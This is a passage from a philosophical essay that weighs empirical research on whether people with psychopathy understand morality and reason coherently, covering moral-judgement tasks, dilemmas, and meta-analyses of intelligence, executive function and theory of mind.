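Kennett and Matthews, like many other philosophers, use case histories as part of their evidence that psychopaths are incoherent. One of Hare's subjects called his mother the most beautiful person in the world, admitted stealing her jewellery, and added that he never really knew "the bitch". Another man described a kidnapping and murder and then advised his interviewer to practise caring, communication and compassion in his relationships.

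Kennett and Matthews treat this kind of erratic, contradictory speech as a sign that the speakers aren't unified agents. They might be right, but the first man may have been lying when he praised his mother, and the second may have been enjoying the interviewer's discomfort. People who contradict themselves don't necessarily hold contradictory beliefs, especially if they lie a lot.

The stories that reach philosophers are also a biased selection. A psychiatrist who writes a book about psychopathy will choose striking cases over a patient who lives quietly on his wife's money. The stories also lack a comparison group. Plenty of robbers without psychopathy have done something ridiculous for very little money, so the beer robbery is evidence about psychopathy only if robbers with psychopathy do such things more often. At most, the anecdotes show that callousness and terrible judgement can occur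 in the same person.

Jalava and Griffiths (2017), in *Philosophers on Psychopaths*, argue that philosophers have made this sort of mistake systematically. Many philosophers think that people with psychopathy aren't morally responsible because the abilities behind moral reasoning are seriously impaired in them. Jalava and Griffiths reviewed four kinds of evidence that philosophers cite: case studies, tests of whether people distinguish moral rules from conventions, experiments on whether people learn to fear a signal of something unpleasant, and tests of whether people recognise emotions in faces. They conclude that several philosophers, perhaps following social scientists, misinterpreted or simplified the data to support their own views.

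The poor evidence that people with psychopathy have a moral impairment is a problem for both sides. Nichols based his claim about moral rules and conventions on a small 1995 study by James Blair, and Sackris reports that every later attempt to reproduce the result has failed. Prinz needs evidence that people with psychopathy lack certain emotions and can't make moral judgements. The rationalists who accepted the impairment, and argued that poor reasoning explains it better, may have been explaining something that doesn't exist. But poor evidence of impairment doesn't show that people with psychopathy reason normally, so Zavaliy can't count this criticism as support for rational amoralists.

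Sackris also doubts the moral impairment on theoretical grounds. He argues that because the brain has no special system for moral judgement, nobody could lose the ability to judge morally while keeping the rest of his judgement intact. The premise may be true, but the conclusion doesn't follow. There is presumably no part of the brain just for judging French wine, yet some people with excellent judgement choose it badly because they never took an interest in it. Someone who has never been interested in other people's welfare might be bad at moral questions for the same reason.

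### Whether callousness can occur without the failures

Maibom and Kennett find impulsivity, grandiosity and unrealistic goals in people with psychopathy partly because Hare's checklist selects for these traits. Their finding doesn't show that callousness causes these failures or even usually accompanies them.

The businessman, physician and psychiatrist whom Cleckley counted as incomplete cases may have been callous people who managed their lives well enough. But we have only his impressions of them, and he didn't measure how callous they were or how well they reasoned. The prison study in which charm and manipulation went with slightly better scores on some mental tests is also some evidence against Litton's prediction. However, charm is different from callousness, and tests of mental control don't measure whether someone can run his life.

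If researchers did find a thoroughly callous person who planned carefully, learned from mistakes and held consistent beliefs, rationalists could still say that he failed to respond to other people's reasons. Parfit would. But they would have to argue for this as Parfit did, and couldn't point to the man's criminal record or his chaotic career. What the evidence can tell us is how closely callousness and incoherence go together in people. The two sides expect different answers to at least five questions:

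- *Moral understanding.* Do callous people know which acts are wrong, and why? Prinz expects them not to make real moral judgements at all. A rational amoralist would make normal judgements and ignore them.
- *General cognitive ability.* Maibom and Kennett expect trouble with attention, planning and self-control. The important comparison is between callous people and equally reckless people who aren't callous.
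- *Learning.* When people with psychopathy repeat a costly mistake, have they failed to notice the cost, or do they not mind it? Someone who notices the cost, minds it more than he wants the gain, and carries on regardless is the best candidate for structural irrationality.
- *Social strategy.* A selfish but rational agent should cooperate whenever it pays and cheat whenever that pays better. Cheating that predictably leaves the cheater worse off suggests poor reasoning, or else a wish to hurt someone.
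- *Care for one's own future.* Kennett, Litton and Watson all expect people who can't respond to others' interests to neglect their own later interests too. Humeans see no reason why a callous man shouldn't look after his health and pay into a pension.

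## Whether psychopaths know right from wrong

A rational amoralist makes real moral judgements but isn't moved by them, so people with psychopathy can be examples only if they make such judgements. Cleckley doubted that they do, and in a passage that Sackris quotes, he compares a patient to a colour-blind man who can repeat the right words but cannot realise that he doesn't understand them. Psychologists have since tested the moral judgement of people with psychopathy in several ways and found it much less impaired than Cleckley's comparison suggests.

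### Internalism and inverted commas

Externalists such as Brink reject internalism, whose full name is motivational internalism, and some of them point to psychopathy as evidence. These three claims can't all be true:

1. Anyone who judges that an act is wrong has some motive not to do it.
2. Some people with psychopathy judge that it is wrong to hurt others.
3. Those people have no motive not to hurt others.

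(A counterexample to Smith's weaker version of internalism would also have to be rational.)

Externalists give up the first claim. Smith gives up the second, because he thinks such people call acts wrong only in an "inverted commas" sense, meaning that other people call them wrong. A father with no interest in fashion might learn to tell without fail which trainers his daughter's friends consider cool, but he would be reporting their taste, not his own. Smith compares such people to someone blind from birth who has found a reliable way to apply colour words. We might hesitate to say that this person has fully mastered the concept of red.

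Kennett and the psychologist Cordelia Fine defended a similar view in 2008. According to Wonderly, they argued that people with psychopathy have trouble telling moral rules from conventions, make exceptions of themselves when they form value judgements, and misuse moral words in conversation. Roskies replied that this shows only that psychopaths reason differently about moral norms. Their moral concepts may be impaired but are probably still moral concepts. This limited point seems right, since a child who thinks that whales are fish has a poor concept of a whale but is still thinking about whales.

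The inverted-commas reply is also hard to apply to anyone who disagrees with the majority. Suppose a man says that eating meat is wrong, although everyone he knows thinks it is fine, and then eats a steak without reluctance. He can't be reporting what other people call wrong. In experiments on moral rules, researchers mostly ask about acts that nearly everybody condemns, so they are unlikely to find such a person.

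The third claim is hard to establish because a robber may have felt a faint reluctance that the money easily outweighed, and nobody can show that his reluctance was exactly zero. Internalists could use this to explain away almost any counterexample, but a motive too weak to detect would be only a weak connection between judgement and action.

### Moral rules and conventions

The evidence that philosophers cite most often comes from the moral/conventional task, which the psychologist Elliot Turiel and his colleagues developed for children. The interviewer describes moral offences, such as hitting someone or pulling their hair, and breaches of convention, such as drinking soup from the bowl or talking in class without raising one's hand. For each act, the interviewer asks whether it is wrong and why, how serious it is, and whether it would be all right if an authority allowed it. Most people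 say that talking without raising a hand would be acceptable if the teacher allowed it, but that hitting another pupil would still be wrong. Children can make this distinction from about the age of three.

In 1995 Blair gave the task to a small sample of patients in psychiatric hospitals who, according to *Morality, Risk-Taking and Psychopathic Tendencies*, had the legal classification of Psychopathic Disorder. They had trouble with the distinction, and tended to say that breaking a convention would be wrong even if an authority allowed it. One might expect the opposite error from someone without a conscience, which is to treat hitting like talking out of turn, as wrong only because of a rule.

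Blair suggested that the psychopaths he tested were trying to show how thoroughly they had reformed, hoping to be released sooner. *Psychopaths and blame* (Levy, 2013) points out that their answers could also mean that they see all rules as moral. If Blair's explanation is correct, his result is poor evidence of moral ignorance, because a patient who understood the distinction between moral and conventional rules would have had the same incentive to hide that understanding.

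Cima, Tonnaer and Hauser, in *Psychopaths know right from wrong but don’t care*, raise two further doubts. The adults in Blair's study heard stories written for children, and young offenders with psychopathic traits have shown the opposite bias, judging most acts permissible. It is hard to see why the same emotional deficit would make teenagers too lenient and adults too strict. Sackris says that experiments have largely failed to confirm a moral incapacity. Levy sees partial support for Blair in a study of young people in which those high in psychopathy could tell which offences were moral but didn't reliably use independence from authority to do so.

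Aharoni, Sinnott-Armstrong and Kiehl removed the incentive to exaggerate in *Can psychopathic offenders discern moral wrongs?* (2012). They told 109 prisoners that exactly half of the acts on a list were wrong whatever the rules said, and asked them to pick out that half. A prisoner might know which four of eight acts are moral offences but want to look law-abiding. In Blair's version, he can call all eight wrong regardless of the rules, making four errors. In the forced-choice version, he can pick only four, so he leaves out the conventional offences and makes no errors.

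Total psychopathy scores didn't predict how well the prisoners did, but IQ and some narrower psychopathic traits did. The researchers concluded that there isn't enough evidence to say that people with psychopathy can't know what is morally wrong.

Levy thinks the new version is too easy. Telling the prisoners how many acts belonged in each category helped them, and intelligence explained 54% of the variation in their answers. He also argues that the researchers changed the question from what the prisoners thought was wrong to what most people think is wrong. An anthropologist could do very well on such a test about a culture whose morality she rejects.

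The second complaint is more serious, because a test of what most people think can't distinguish real moral judgement from judgement in inverted commas. Knowing that half the acts are moral offences doesn't tell a prisoner which half, so one who guessed would still get only about 50% right. Levy also notes that prisoners with higher scores on the affective facet, the part of the checklist that covers callousness and lack of remorse, did worse, a pattern that total scores alone would not have shown.

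Even a perfect score wouldn't prove much if the task is a bad test of morality. Levy points out that pinching someone hurts them but is less serious than blocking a motorway entrance at rush hour, and that boxers permit each other to punch. Some religious believers think that all moral rules depend on God's authority, and although they may be mistaken, they clearly make moral judgements.

### Moral dilemmas

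Other researchers have used dilemmas about sacrificing one person to save several. In the best-known pair, a runaway train is about to kill five people. Someone can save them by flipping a switch that sends the train towards one person in the first dilemma, and by pushing a heavy man off a footbridge into its path in the second. Most people find flipping the switch more acceptable, although one person dies either way.

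Cima and colleagues (2010) gave 21 moral dilemmas to 14 offenders with psychopathy (a PCL-R score of 26 or more), 23 other offenders and 35 men without convictions. Seven dilemmas were impersonal, like the switch case in the trolley problem, and 14 involved direct physical harm. All three groups accepted the impersonal harms more often, and the groups did not differ significantly. The groups also gave similar answers when asked how important it is to keep promises and not to steal. Cima and colleagues concluded that people with psychopathy know right from wrong but don't care.

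The evidence that psychopaths know right from wrong is weaker than the paper's title suggests. With only 14 psychopathic offenders, the researchers could easily have missed a real difference. The psychopathic group was more willing on average to do the harm in eight of the 11 dilemmas in which harming one person would help others, and in four of those eight the gap was 20 to 40 percentage points. The researchers also asked "Would you do it?", so participants were predicting their own behavior. A rational amoralist might well say that pushing the man is wrong and that he would do it anyway.

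As for "don't care", the researchers found that the psychopathic offenders' levels of cortisol, a stress hormone, didn't rise significantly during a stressful test. But staying calm under stress is different from not caring about other people. The non-psychopathic offenders also had convictions for murder and sexual offences, so they too had done things they apparently knew were wrong.

Other experiments had different results. Marshall, Watts and Lilienfeld (2016), in *Do Psychopathic Individuals Possess a Misaligned Moral Compass?*, describe one in which students with more psychopathic traits were more willing to sacrifice one person for several. In another, psychopathic prisoners were more willing to do so in impersonal dilemmas, while in personal dilemmas the difference was greatest among those with low anxiety. A third team studied 102 French students and reported in its paper's title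 that psychopathic traits alter moral choice but not moral judgement. *Rational, emotional, or both?* offers an explanation for the mixed results. It reports that the four facets of the PCL-R had contrasting relationships with people's decisions, so their effects may cancel out in studies that use total scores.

A more basic problem with dilemmas is that philosophers don't agree on the answers. Utilitarians think one should push the man off the bridge to save the other five. A person who says he would push may have thought carefully about the five lives, or he may just not mind killing someone. Neither reason shows that he doesn't know right from wrong.

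### What the studies show together

Marshall and colleagues pooled 27 samples from 23 studies, with 4,376 people. Some of the studies used dilemmas, and the others used tests based on the work of the psychologist Lawrence Kohlberg, which score people's reasons instead of their verdicts. In one such test, people decide whether a man should steal a drug to save his dying wife. They get low scores for reasons about punishment or self-interest and high scores for appeals to general principles such as human rights.

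In a second analysis, Marshall and colleagues pooled nine samples from six studies, with 4,294 people, that used the Moral Foundations Questionnaire. This asks how much weight people give to five kinds of moral concern. The results of both analyses were:

| Measure | Correlation with psychopathy |
|---|---|
| Unusual moral judgement, overall | 0.14 |
| – Dilemmas | 0.16 |
| – Kohlberg-style reasoning | 0.10 (not significant) |
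| Concern about harm | −0.26 |
| Concern about fairness | −0.17 |
| Concern about purity | −0.15 |
| Concern about authority | −0.14 |
| Concern about loyalty to one's group | −0.07 (not significant) |

A correlation of 0.14 is small. If we split people into halves by how psychopathic they were, and their answers into halves by how unusual they were, about 57% of the more psychopathic people would give unusual answers, compared with 43% of the others. The true correlation may be even smaller, because the average was 0.18 in published studies and 0.03 in unpublished ones, although this difference fell just short of statistical significance. For dilemmas, a more unusual answer only meant more willingness to sacrifice one person for several, which isn't necessarily a mistake.

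Marshall and colleagues find at best modest support for the idea that people with psychopathy fail to understand moral principles. I trust this conclusion more for people with psychopathic traits in general than for those with extreme psychopathy.

Only six of the samples, with 238 people in total, used the full PCL-R. Correlations in individual samples varied widely, from −0.41 to 0.67. None of the studies used the moral/conventional task.

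Sackris describes contrary evidence from a 2016 experiment in which people with psychopathy saw words for acts such as stealing, charity and euthanasia, and were more likely than others to rate wrong acts as "not wrong". Marshall and colleagues, however, cite a 1977 study in which psychopaths scored higher than other people on Kohlberg's interview. They also describe an unpublished study of 29 violent offenders in which those with more callous and shallow emotions appealed to advanced moral principles more often, while those with more of the other psychopathic traits did so less often. This fits the idea that recklessness interferes with moral reasoning and callousness doesn't, but 29 men are far too few to establish it.

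The questionnaire measures concern rather than knowledge, and someone can know that cruelty is wrong and still give suffering little weight. Marshall and colleagues compare the differences to differences in taste, and they found that psychopathy's link with concern about harm wasn't clearly stronger than its links with the other concerns. Half of their participants came from a single online study, but the pattern isn't limited to internet volunteers. Aharoni, Antonenko and Kiehl (2011), in *Disparities in the moral intuitions of criminal offenders*, gave the questionnaire to 222 male offenders, and Levy reports that those high in psychopathy scored lower on harm and fairness but normally or nearly normally on the rest.

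### Knowing and appreciating

In many places, the insanity defence depends on whether a defendant could appreciate that his act was wrong, which legally means more than knowing it. In *Are Psychopaths Responsible?*, Sinnott-Armstrong proposes measuring appreciation by automatic reactions. He and his collaborators showed prisoners words such as "murder" and tested whether each word made their next response more negative. The reaction happens in under a second, so it is hard to fake. Prisoners low in psychopathy showed the effect. In those high in psychopathy, it was much weaker or absent for moral wrongs, although they reacted normally to unpleasant things unrelated to morality. Sinnott-Armstrong concludes that when they call an act wrong, they are in effect only reporting what other people call wrong.

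The experiment is clever, but the conclusion doesn't easily follow from it. Sinnott-Armstrong modelled his method on research into implicit bias, which finds that many people who believe in racial equality have automatic reactions that favour one race. We don't usually conclude that these people believe in equality only in inverted commas. Similarly, a pathologist who has examined hundreds of murder victims might stop reacting to the word "murder" but still believe that murder is wrong.

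A few other studies suggest that the missing reaction is specific to distress. Sackris describes a 1997 experiment in which Blair and his colleagues measured people's skin conductance, a sign of emotional arousal, while they looked at pictures. Men with psychopathy responded less than other men to crying faces, but just as much to a snake or a shark. In *Impact of Psychopathy on Moral Judgments about Causing Fear and Physical Harm*, Cardinale and Marsh argue that ordinary moral dilemmas don't reveal this difference because they test abstract principles. When they asked separately about causing emotional distress, psychopathy did affect people's judgements.

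Brain scans have been less helpful. Cima and colleagues cite a study in which people with psychopathy judged dilemmas normally but had less activity in the amygdala, a region involved in fear, and more in a region involved in conscious reasoning. This would fit the idea that they reach the usual answers by reasoning, without the feelings that usually accompany them. But Sackris reports that Deming and Koenigs pooled 25 imaging studies in 2022, found no reduction in amygdala activity, and failed to reproduce the findings of an earlier analysis that used many of the same studies.

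### Why the results can't settle the argument about internalism

A man who says that stealing is wrong and then steals may believe that it is wrong and not care, or he may know that other people think so and privately disagree. He is an amoralist only in the first case. In the second, he does nothing that he himself considers wrong, so internalists can easily explain his behavior, though he could still be a rational psychopath.

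Levy suspects that many people with psychopathy resemble the second man. An anthropologist can list a tribe's rules without believing in them, and knowing that an act is wrong requires believing that it is. Levy predicts that if researchers ask the right questions and remove any reward for looking good, people with psychopathy will deny that some moral rules bind them. This improves on the usual inverted-commas reply because an experiment could prove it wrong without measuring motivation.

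*Beyond Trolleyology* comes close to testing this. In the study, American online workers judged a set of dilemmas. Some said whether they personally found each act acceptable, and others said whether society would. If psychopathy only made people worse at knowing society's standards, it should have been related to both sets of answers in the same way. If it only changed their personal standards, it should have had little to do with their answers about society. The results suggest that both happen. So Levy may be partly right, but these were ordinary workers with varying levels of psychopathic traits, and few are likely to have been extreme cases.

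In *Psychopathy and internalism* (2016), Victor Kumar suggests another way to settle the matter, which is to treat moral judgement as a natural kind, a category whose nature scientists can discover, as chemists discovered what water is. We could then find out what moral judgements have in common without assuming that they motivate people. By the criterion he favours, the capacity for moral judgement is impaired but not absent in people with psychopathy. They are therefore not counterexamples to internalism, but Kumar thinks their moral deficits still count against it because it can't explain them.

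His approach is sensible, but it needs a criterion both sides accept. The obvious candidate is the set of features the moral/conventional task measures, but Levy's examples of boxers and religious believers show how easily people can dispute those features. The claim that the capacity is impaired also depends on evidence that has weakened since Blair's first study.

Suppose researchers eventually find a man who passes every test of moral understanding. He applies moral principles to new cases, disagrees with the majority when he thinks it is mistaken, and insists in private that cruelty is wrong, but none of this motivates him at all. An externalist would call him an amoralist, and a determined internalist would say his lack of motivation proves he never really judged cruelty wrong. They could agree on every experimental result and still disagree about whether to call what he does moral judgement.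 Either way, he would be indifferent to other people, and they would have to look at how he plans, learns and runs his life to find out whether he was rational.

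## Intelligence, planning and self-control in psychopathy

Psychologists have given mental tests to tens of thousands of people whose psychopathic traits they also measured, and the results don't fit either Cleckley's view or Maibom's very well. Cleckley thought the typical psychopath was cleverer than other people, and films usually portray him that way. Maibom expects nearly the opposite, because she thinks inattention, impulsiveness and bad planning help to explain why people with psychopathy behave badly.

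Most of these results concern psychopathy as a whole, but what matters for the rational psychopath is whether callousness itself goes with weaker thinking.

### Intelligence

*Psychopathy, intelligence and emotional responding in a non-forensic sample* quotes Cleckley's claim that the psychopath has "a superior general objective intelligence", and notes that Hare and a colleague later saw little reason to believe it. In *A Meta-Analytic Review of the Dark Triad–Intelligence Connection*, O'Boyle, Forsyth and colleagues (2013) tested the "evil genius" hypothesis, that very intelligent people tend to be exploitative, against the "compensatory" hypothesis, that less intelligent people manipulate others to make up for their disadvantage. Across 48 samples, they found no consistent relationship in either direction, but they excluded prisoners, psychiatric patients and children.

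*Untangling intelligence, psychopathy, antisocial personality disorder, & conduct problems* (Sánchez de Ribera, Kavish and colleagues, 2019) included these groups and pooled 94 studies of psychopathy and related disorders, with 46,784 people. The correlation between IQ and total psychopathy was −0.07. If someone is one standard deviation above average in psychopathy, we should expect his IQ to be about one point below average, a difference too small to notice.

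The total hides some differences between the four facets of the PCL-R. Sánchez de Ribera and colleagues report these correlations, where an asterisk marks a statistically significant result:

| Facet | Full IQ | Verbal IQ | Non-verbal IQ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Interpersonal (charm, manipulation) | 0.14* | −0.03 | 0.05 |
| Affective (callousness, lack of remorse) | −0.16* | −0.18* | −0.12* |
| Lifestyle (impulsivity, irresponsibility) | −0.05 | −0.19* | −0.17* |
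| Antisocial (poor control, offending) | −0.12 | −0.18* | −0.20* |

The first row gives only weak support to the idea of the evil genius. Charming manipulators scored higher on full IQ but not on verbal or non-verbal ability, which is strange because full IQ combines the two. This is probably because different studies reported different scores. *General Intelligence and the Dark Triad* (Michels, 2022) reviewed 143 studies, using stricter inclusion rules, and found no relationship between the interpersonal facet and intelligence. Michels also makes the sensible point that people who tend to manipulate others aren't necessarily good at it.

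The callous facet is the only one with a significant negative correlation in every column. *Facets of Psychopathy, Intelligence, and Aggressive Antisocial Behaviors in Young Violent Offenders* similarly reports that the affective facet was the only one of the four that correlated with intelligence, and that the correlation was weak and negative. So callous people seem to be slightly less intelligent on average. A correlation of −0.16 amounts to about two and a half fewer IQ points for each standard deviation increase in callousness.

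The pooled correlations don't show that callousness itself is linked to weak thinking. They don't hold recklessness constant, and people who score high on the affective facet often score high on the lifestyle and antisocial facets too. Part of the correlation could also come from how assessors score the interview, since a man who can't find words for his regrets may sound as if he has none.

Sánchez de Ribera and colleagues found that boldness, unlike callousness, was associated with slightly higher IQ (0.15). They didn't give a separate figure for meanness because they combined it with disinhibition. The results varied widely between studies, and the researchers couldn't explain why.

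The overall relationship could be stronger than these averages suggest. Michels's average correlation across studies was −0.075, but the correlation was −0.32 when Michels combined the raw scores of 966 people from seven samples. Most of those samples had shown about −0.1 separately, perhaps because each covered too narrow a range of people to show the full relationship. But combining samples can also produce a correlation that doesn't exist within any of them. For example, one sample might come from a prison unit where psychopathy scores are high and IQs are low, and another from a clinic where the reverse is true. The combined data would show a negative correlation even if intelligence and psychopathy were unrelated within each place. The average of more than a hundred studies is probably a better guide than these seven samples.

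### Planning and other executive functions

An intelligent person can still be bad at planning, so tests of executive functions bear more directly on Maibom's argument than intelligence tests do. In a typical planning test, a person moves coloured balls or discs between pegs to copy a pattern in as few moves as possible. Other tests measure inhibition of habitual responses, shifting between rules, and working memory.

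*Executive functions in psychopathy* (Burghart, Schmidt and Mier, 2024) pooled 50 studies with 5,694 people from 12 countries. It reports the results as Cohen's d, the difference between two groups' averages divided by the standard deviation, which measures how much people within a group differ. A negative d means the more psychopathic people did worse.

For all the tests together, d was −0.23. If scores follow the usual bell curve, the two groups' distributions would overlap by about 91%, and a randomly chosen person from the more psychopathic group would outperform one from the other group about 44% of the time. The difference was larger for planning (d = −0.50), but the distributions would still overlap by about 80%, and the more psychopathic person would plan better 36% of the time.

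Burghart and colleagues then compared groups of traits. The middle columns of the table split psychopathic traits into two groups, and the last three columns cover boldness, meanness and disinhibition, the traits in the triarchic model.

| Test | Psychopathy as a whole | Interpersonal/affective | Lifestyle/antisocial | Boldness | Meanness | Disinhibition |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| All tests | −0.23 | −0.06 | −0.25 | 0.06 | −0.05 | −0.29 |
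| Inhibition | −0.20 | −0.07 | −0.23 | 0.01 | −0.06 | −0.29 |
| Planning | −0.50 | −0.12 | −0.44 | 0.09 | −0.11 | −0.46 |
| Shifting | −0.12 | 0.15 | −0.06 | 0.25 | 0.09 | −0.15 |
| Working memory | −0.13 | 0.02 | −0.24 | 0.27 | −0.05 | −0.34 |

The lifestyle and antisocial traits account for most of the deficit in executive function. For interpersonal and affective traits, the overall difference is −0.06, small enough that the distributions would overlap by about 98%. Burghart and colleagues conclude that poor executive function is associated with antisocial and disinhibited traits and isn't a central feature of psychopathy. They also cite a review of antisocial personality disorder that found deficits about twice as large as those in their own analysis. This fits their conclusion, since the criteria for that disorder mostly describe reckless and criminal behaviour.

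The column for meanness matters most here because meanness is the closest of these traits to callousness. None of its five results is statistically significant, and the one for shifting is slightly positive. Burghart and colleagues' own figures therefore hardly support their statement that meanness, along with disinhibition, was associated with deficits in every area.

This is a problem for Maibom and also for Litton, who expects people who can't grasp moral reasons to have wider faults in their reasoning. If callousness and bad planning had a common source, mean people should plan badly even when they aren't especially reckless. But the 95% confidence interval for meanness and planning runs from −0.42 to 0.20, which doesn't rule out a moderate deficit.

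There are several other reasons to be careful with these numbers:

- *Publication bias.* Small studies tended to report larger deficits, both for planning and for all tests together. This often happens when small studies with dull results stay unpublished. Burghart and colleagues think that the true figures are probably smaller.
- *Variation between results.* On their estimates of how much the true effect varies, individual results for all tests could range from roughly −1.1 to +0.6, so the average says little about what the next study will find. The deficits were larger in samples with more women, who made up only about a quarter of the participants.
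- *The choice of scale.* The contrast between trait groups is much less clear on the PCL-R and similar scales alone. For planning, d was −0.39 for Factor 1 and −0.52 for Factor 2. Only three studies contributed to these figures, but they are a warning that the contrast may depend partly on counting boldness as an interpersonal trait.
- *Self-report.* Five studies supplied the planning figures for boldness, meanness and disinhibition. The largest of them measured planning with a rating questionnaire instead of a puzzle. People who say on one questionnaire that they act without thinking will probably say so on another, which would exaggerate the figure for disinhibition.

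Burghart and colleagues also included only tests without rewards or punishments, and suspect that people with psychopathy do worse when there is something to win or lose.

### Stopping a response

Poor self-control is supposed to be one of the most obvious features of psychopathy. In *Psychopathy and response inhibition*, Gillespie, Lee and colleagues (2022) looked at two laboratory tasks that measure a very simple kind of self-control. In the go/no-go task, a person gets into the habit of pressing a button when a common symbol appears, and has to hold back when a rarer one appears. In the stop-signal task, the signal to stop comes just after the signal to press, so the person has to cancel a movement already under way.

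Researchers pooled 17 studies with 1,394 people and found a correlation of −0.143 between psychopathy and performance, equivalent to a d of about −0.29. The correlation was almost the same in criminal and non-criminal samples. They call the effect relatively small and doubt that poor inhibition is a core feature of psychopathy.

When they separated the traits, the correlation was −0.036 for interpersonal and affective traits and −0.059 for lifestyle and antisocial traits. Neither correlation was significant, nor was the difference between them. So this review doesn't reproduce the contrast that Burghart and colleagues found, even though impulsivity is a lifestyle trait.

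Gillespie and colleagues infer that the problem may be related to psychopathy as a whole rather than to either group of traits. That seems premature, because only nine of the studies reported the traits separately, so the totals and the trait figures come from partly different people. Most of the studies were also very small, and they typically had about a one in five chance of detecting an effect of the size the review found.

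A few unusually large results may also have raised the overall correlation. In a 1995 Canadian study, psychopathic prisoners wrongly pressed the button about 16 times on average, compared with 3 times for other prisoners. No other gap in the review is nearly as wide, and removing the largest effect lowered the pooled correlation to −0.10.

It is also unclear how well these tasks measure self-control outside the laboratory. Gillespie and colleagues note that people's self-reported impulsivity seldom matches their scores on the tasks. Stopping a finger movement within half a second may have little in common with not spending one's wages on payday.

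### Charm and callousness

The averages for interpersonal and affective traits combine two very different kinds of trait. Charm and manipulation could easily go with quick thinking, but there is no obvious reason for lack of remorse to do so. Rodriguez and colleagues could separate the two because they scored all four PCL-R facets in 811 prisoners, a larger sample than any that Burghart and colleagues had.

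The prisoners took four tests. In three of them, they named as many words as they could that began with a given letter, explained proverbs, and moved discs between pegs to build a tower. The fourth was a colour-word task. One part tested whether they could hold back an automatic answer, and the other also required them to switch between rules. As a group they did fairly well, averaging 10.1 on the tower test, on a scale where the general population averages 10.

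Prisoners with higher interpersonal scores did better on word fluency, proverbs and both parts of the colour-word task. Those with higher antisocial scores did worse on proverbs and both parts of the colour-word task. All the coefficients for the affective facet were negative, but only those for word fluency and proverbs were significant before correction for multiple tests, and neither was significant after it.

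The coefficients appear to be in raw points. If so, a man with full marks for charm and manipulation would score about 3.6 points higher on naming words than a man of the same age with no marks for that facet and the same scores on the others. That is a large gap, exceeding the standard deviation of 3.2 points. Going from no marks to full marks on the affective facet would lower a man's score by about 1.1 points.

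Even so, psychopathic traits explained very little of the variation between prisoners. The statistical models, which also included age, explained about 7% of the variation in word fluency at most, and about 1% of the variation on the tower test. No single factor or facet was significantly related to the tower test, the only test that measured planning. This is some evidence against the planning deficit of −0.39 that Burghart and colleagues found for Factor 1 on similar scales.

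Rodriguez and colleagues report that higher scores on Factor 1 as a whole went with better scores on the verbal tests. This association came entirely from the charming and manipulative half of the factor, so the results don't suggest that callousness improves thinking.

Ratings of charm and scores on the fluency test may partly measure the same skill. An assessor rates a man's charm partly from talking to him, and Rodriguez and colleagues point out that the fluency test rewards a flow of words whether or not they mean much. Someone who talks quickly and easily will tend to do well on both. This overlap would explain why charm helped so much on the fluency test and not at all on the test with discs and pegs.

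These tests could have missed one possible advantage of callousness. Rodriguez and colleagues mention earlier research in which people with high affective scores focused more selectively on whatever was relevant to their task. This could help in work such as surgery. But high affective scores didn't come with better scores on the colour-word task, which mainly requires ignoring distractions.

### Understanding what other people think

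Theory of mind is psychologists' term for the ability to work out what other people believe, want and fear. A selfish person has good reason to use this ability, because it lets him predict and deceive others. In some tests of it, participants look at photographs of people's eyes and judge what each person is feeling. In others, they are given a story in which somebody says something tactless without realising it, and have to explain what went wrong.

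In *Psychopathic traits and theory of mind task performance*, Song, Jones and colleagues (2023) pooled 42 studies with 7,463 people and found that those with more psychopathic traits did slightly worse on theory of mind tasks (a correlation of −0.126). For comparison, they cite correlations with poor theory of mind of about 0.5 for schizophrenia and 0.21 for attention-deficit/hyperactivity disorder.

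Understanding of other people correlated at −0.130 with interpersonal and affective traits, the callous side of psychopathy, and at −0.112 with lifestyle and antisocial traits, the reckless side. The difference is statistically significant but far too small to matter. More importantly, interpersonal and affective traits are associated with poorer understanding of other people, even though they had almost no relationship with executive functions overall.

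Song and colleagues found that psychopathy was correlated with slightly worse performance both on tests of working out what others think (−0.146) and on tests of working out what they feel (−0.118). The difference between the two correlations isn't significant, so the study found no sign that people with psychopathy are good at the first and bad only at the second, as many researchers have supposed. Song and colleagues suggest that manipulative people may rely on shallow flattery and on assumptions about their victims, without really understanding them.

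A swindler can succeed without reading people well, because he doesn't need to be right very often. If he sends the same flattering letter to a hundred widows, he needs only one of them to answer. Victims also remember the man who fooled them and forget the ones whose flattery was obvious, so psychopaths' reputation for reading minds may be based on their successes.

It is hard to say whether poor understanding makes people callous or callousness makes them worse at understanding. Someone with no interest in other people gets less practice at thinking about them, and may not try very hard when a psychologist asks how a stranger in a photograph feels. If so, the low scores reflect indifference rather than faulty reasoning. Still, Hume's sensible knave would make the effort, since misjudging his neighbours could ruin his reputation. The average person with psychopathic traits seems slightly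 worse equipped than other people to live as the knave does.

### Why a low score doesn't show irrationality

Jurjako and Malatesti's point that failing at a task doesn't prove irrationality applies to all of these tests. Burghart and colleagues describe executive functions as abilities, such as the ability to override a strong impulse and do something more appropriate. A man who takes nine moves to solve a peg puzzle that needs only five may be bad at looking ahead. The tests count moves and errors, so their results don't show whether he saw the shorter solution and didn't take it.

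A low score can also come from a lack of interest. Testers assume that everyone wants to do well, but a prisoner who gains nothing from building a tower may decide, sensibly, that it isn't worth much thought.

Tests of inhibition come closer to measuring irrationality, because a person who presses the button on a no-go trial does something he intended not to do. But this is more like a typing error than a failure of reasoning, since his finger moves before he has time to think. A man who resolves to stay sober until his court hearing and then accepts a drink from a friend does have time to notice the conflict. If he still intends to stay sober and still believes this means refusing the drink, he is structurally irrational when he takes it. If he has changed his mind about staying sober, he may only be imprudent.

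Poor inhibition presumably makes lapses like this more likely, so the tests provide some indirect evidence of irrationality. A defender of Maibom could add that it hardly matters whether we call the problem inability or irrationality, because a person who keeps losing track of his plans won't be an effective agent. That is true, and it counts against calling very disinhibited people rational psychopaths if we expect a rational psychopath to be effective as well as coherent. But it doesn't count against calling callous people with normal self-control rational.

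People can also make up for weak abilities. Someone who knows that he forgets things can write a list, and someone who knows that he gets violent when drunk can stay out of bars. If the second person wants above all to stay out of prison and goes to a bar anyway, that is much better evidence of irrationality than a poor score on any peg puzzle.

High intelligence scores don't prove that someone is rational either. Damasio's patient Elliot did well on intelligence tests while he was ruining his life, and the woman with circular preferences for tea, coffee and cocoa could have an IQ of 140.

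## Learning from punishment and loss

Cleckley thought that people with psychopathy fail to learn from experience, and since the 1950s psychologists have tested this with electric shocks, fines and losing cards. Part of Maibom's argument that psychopathy involves irrationality rests on the results. But most of the experiments don't clearly show whether someone who keeps making a penalized mistake hasn't noticed the penalty, doesn't mind it, or minds it and carries on anyway.

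### Lykken's maze

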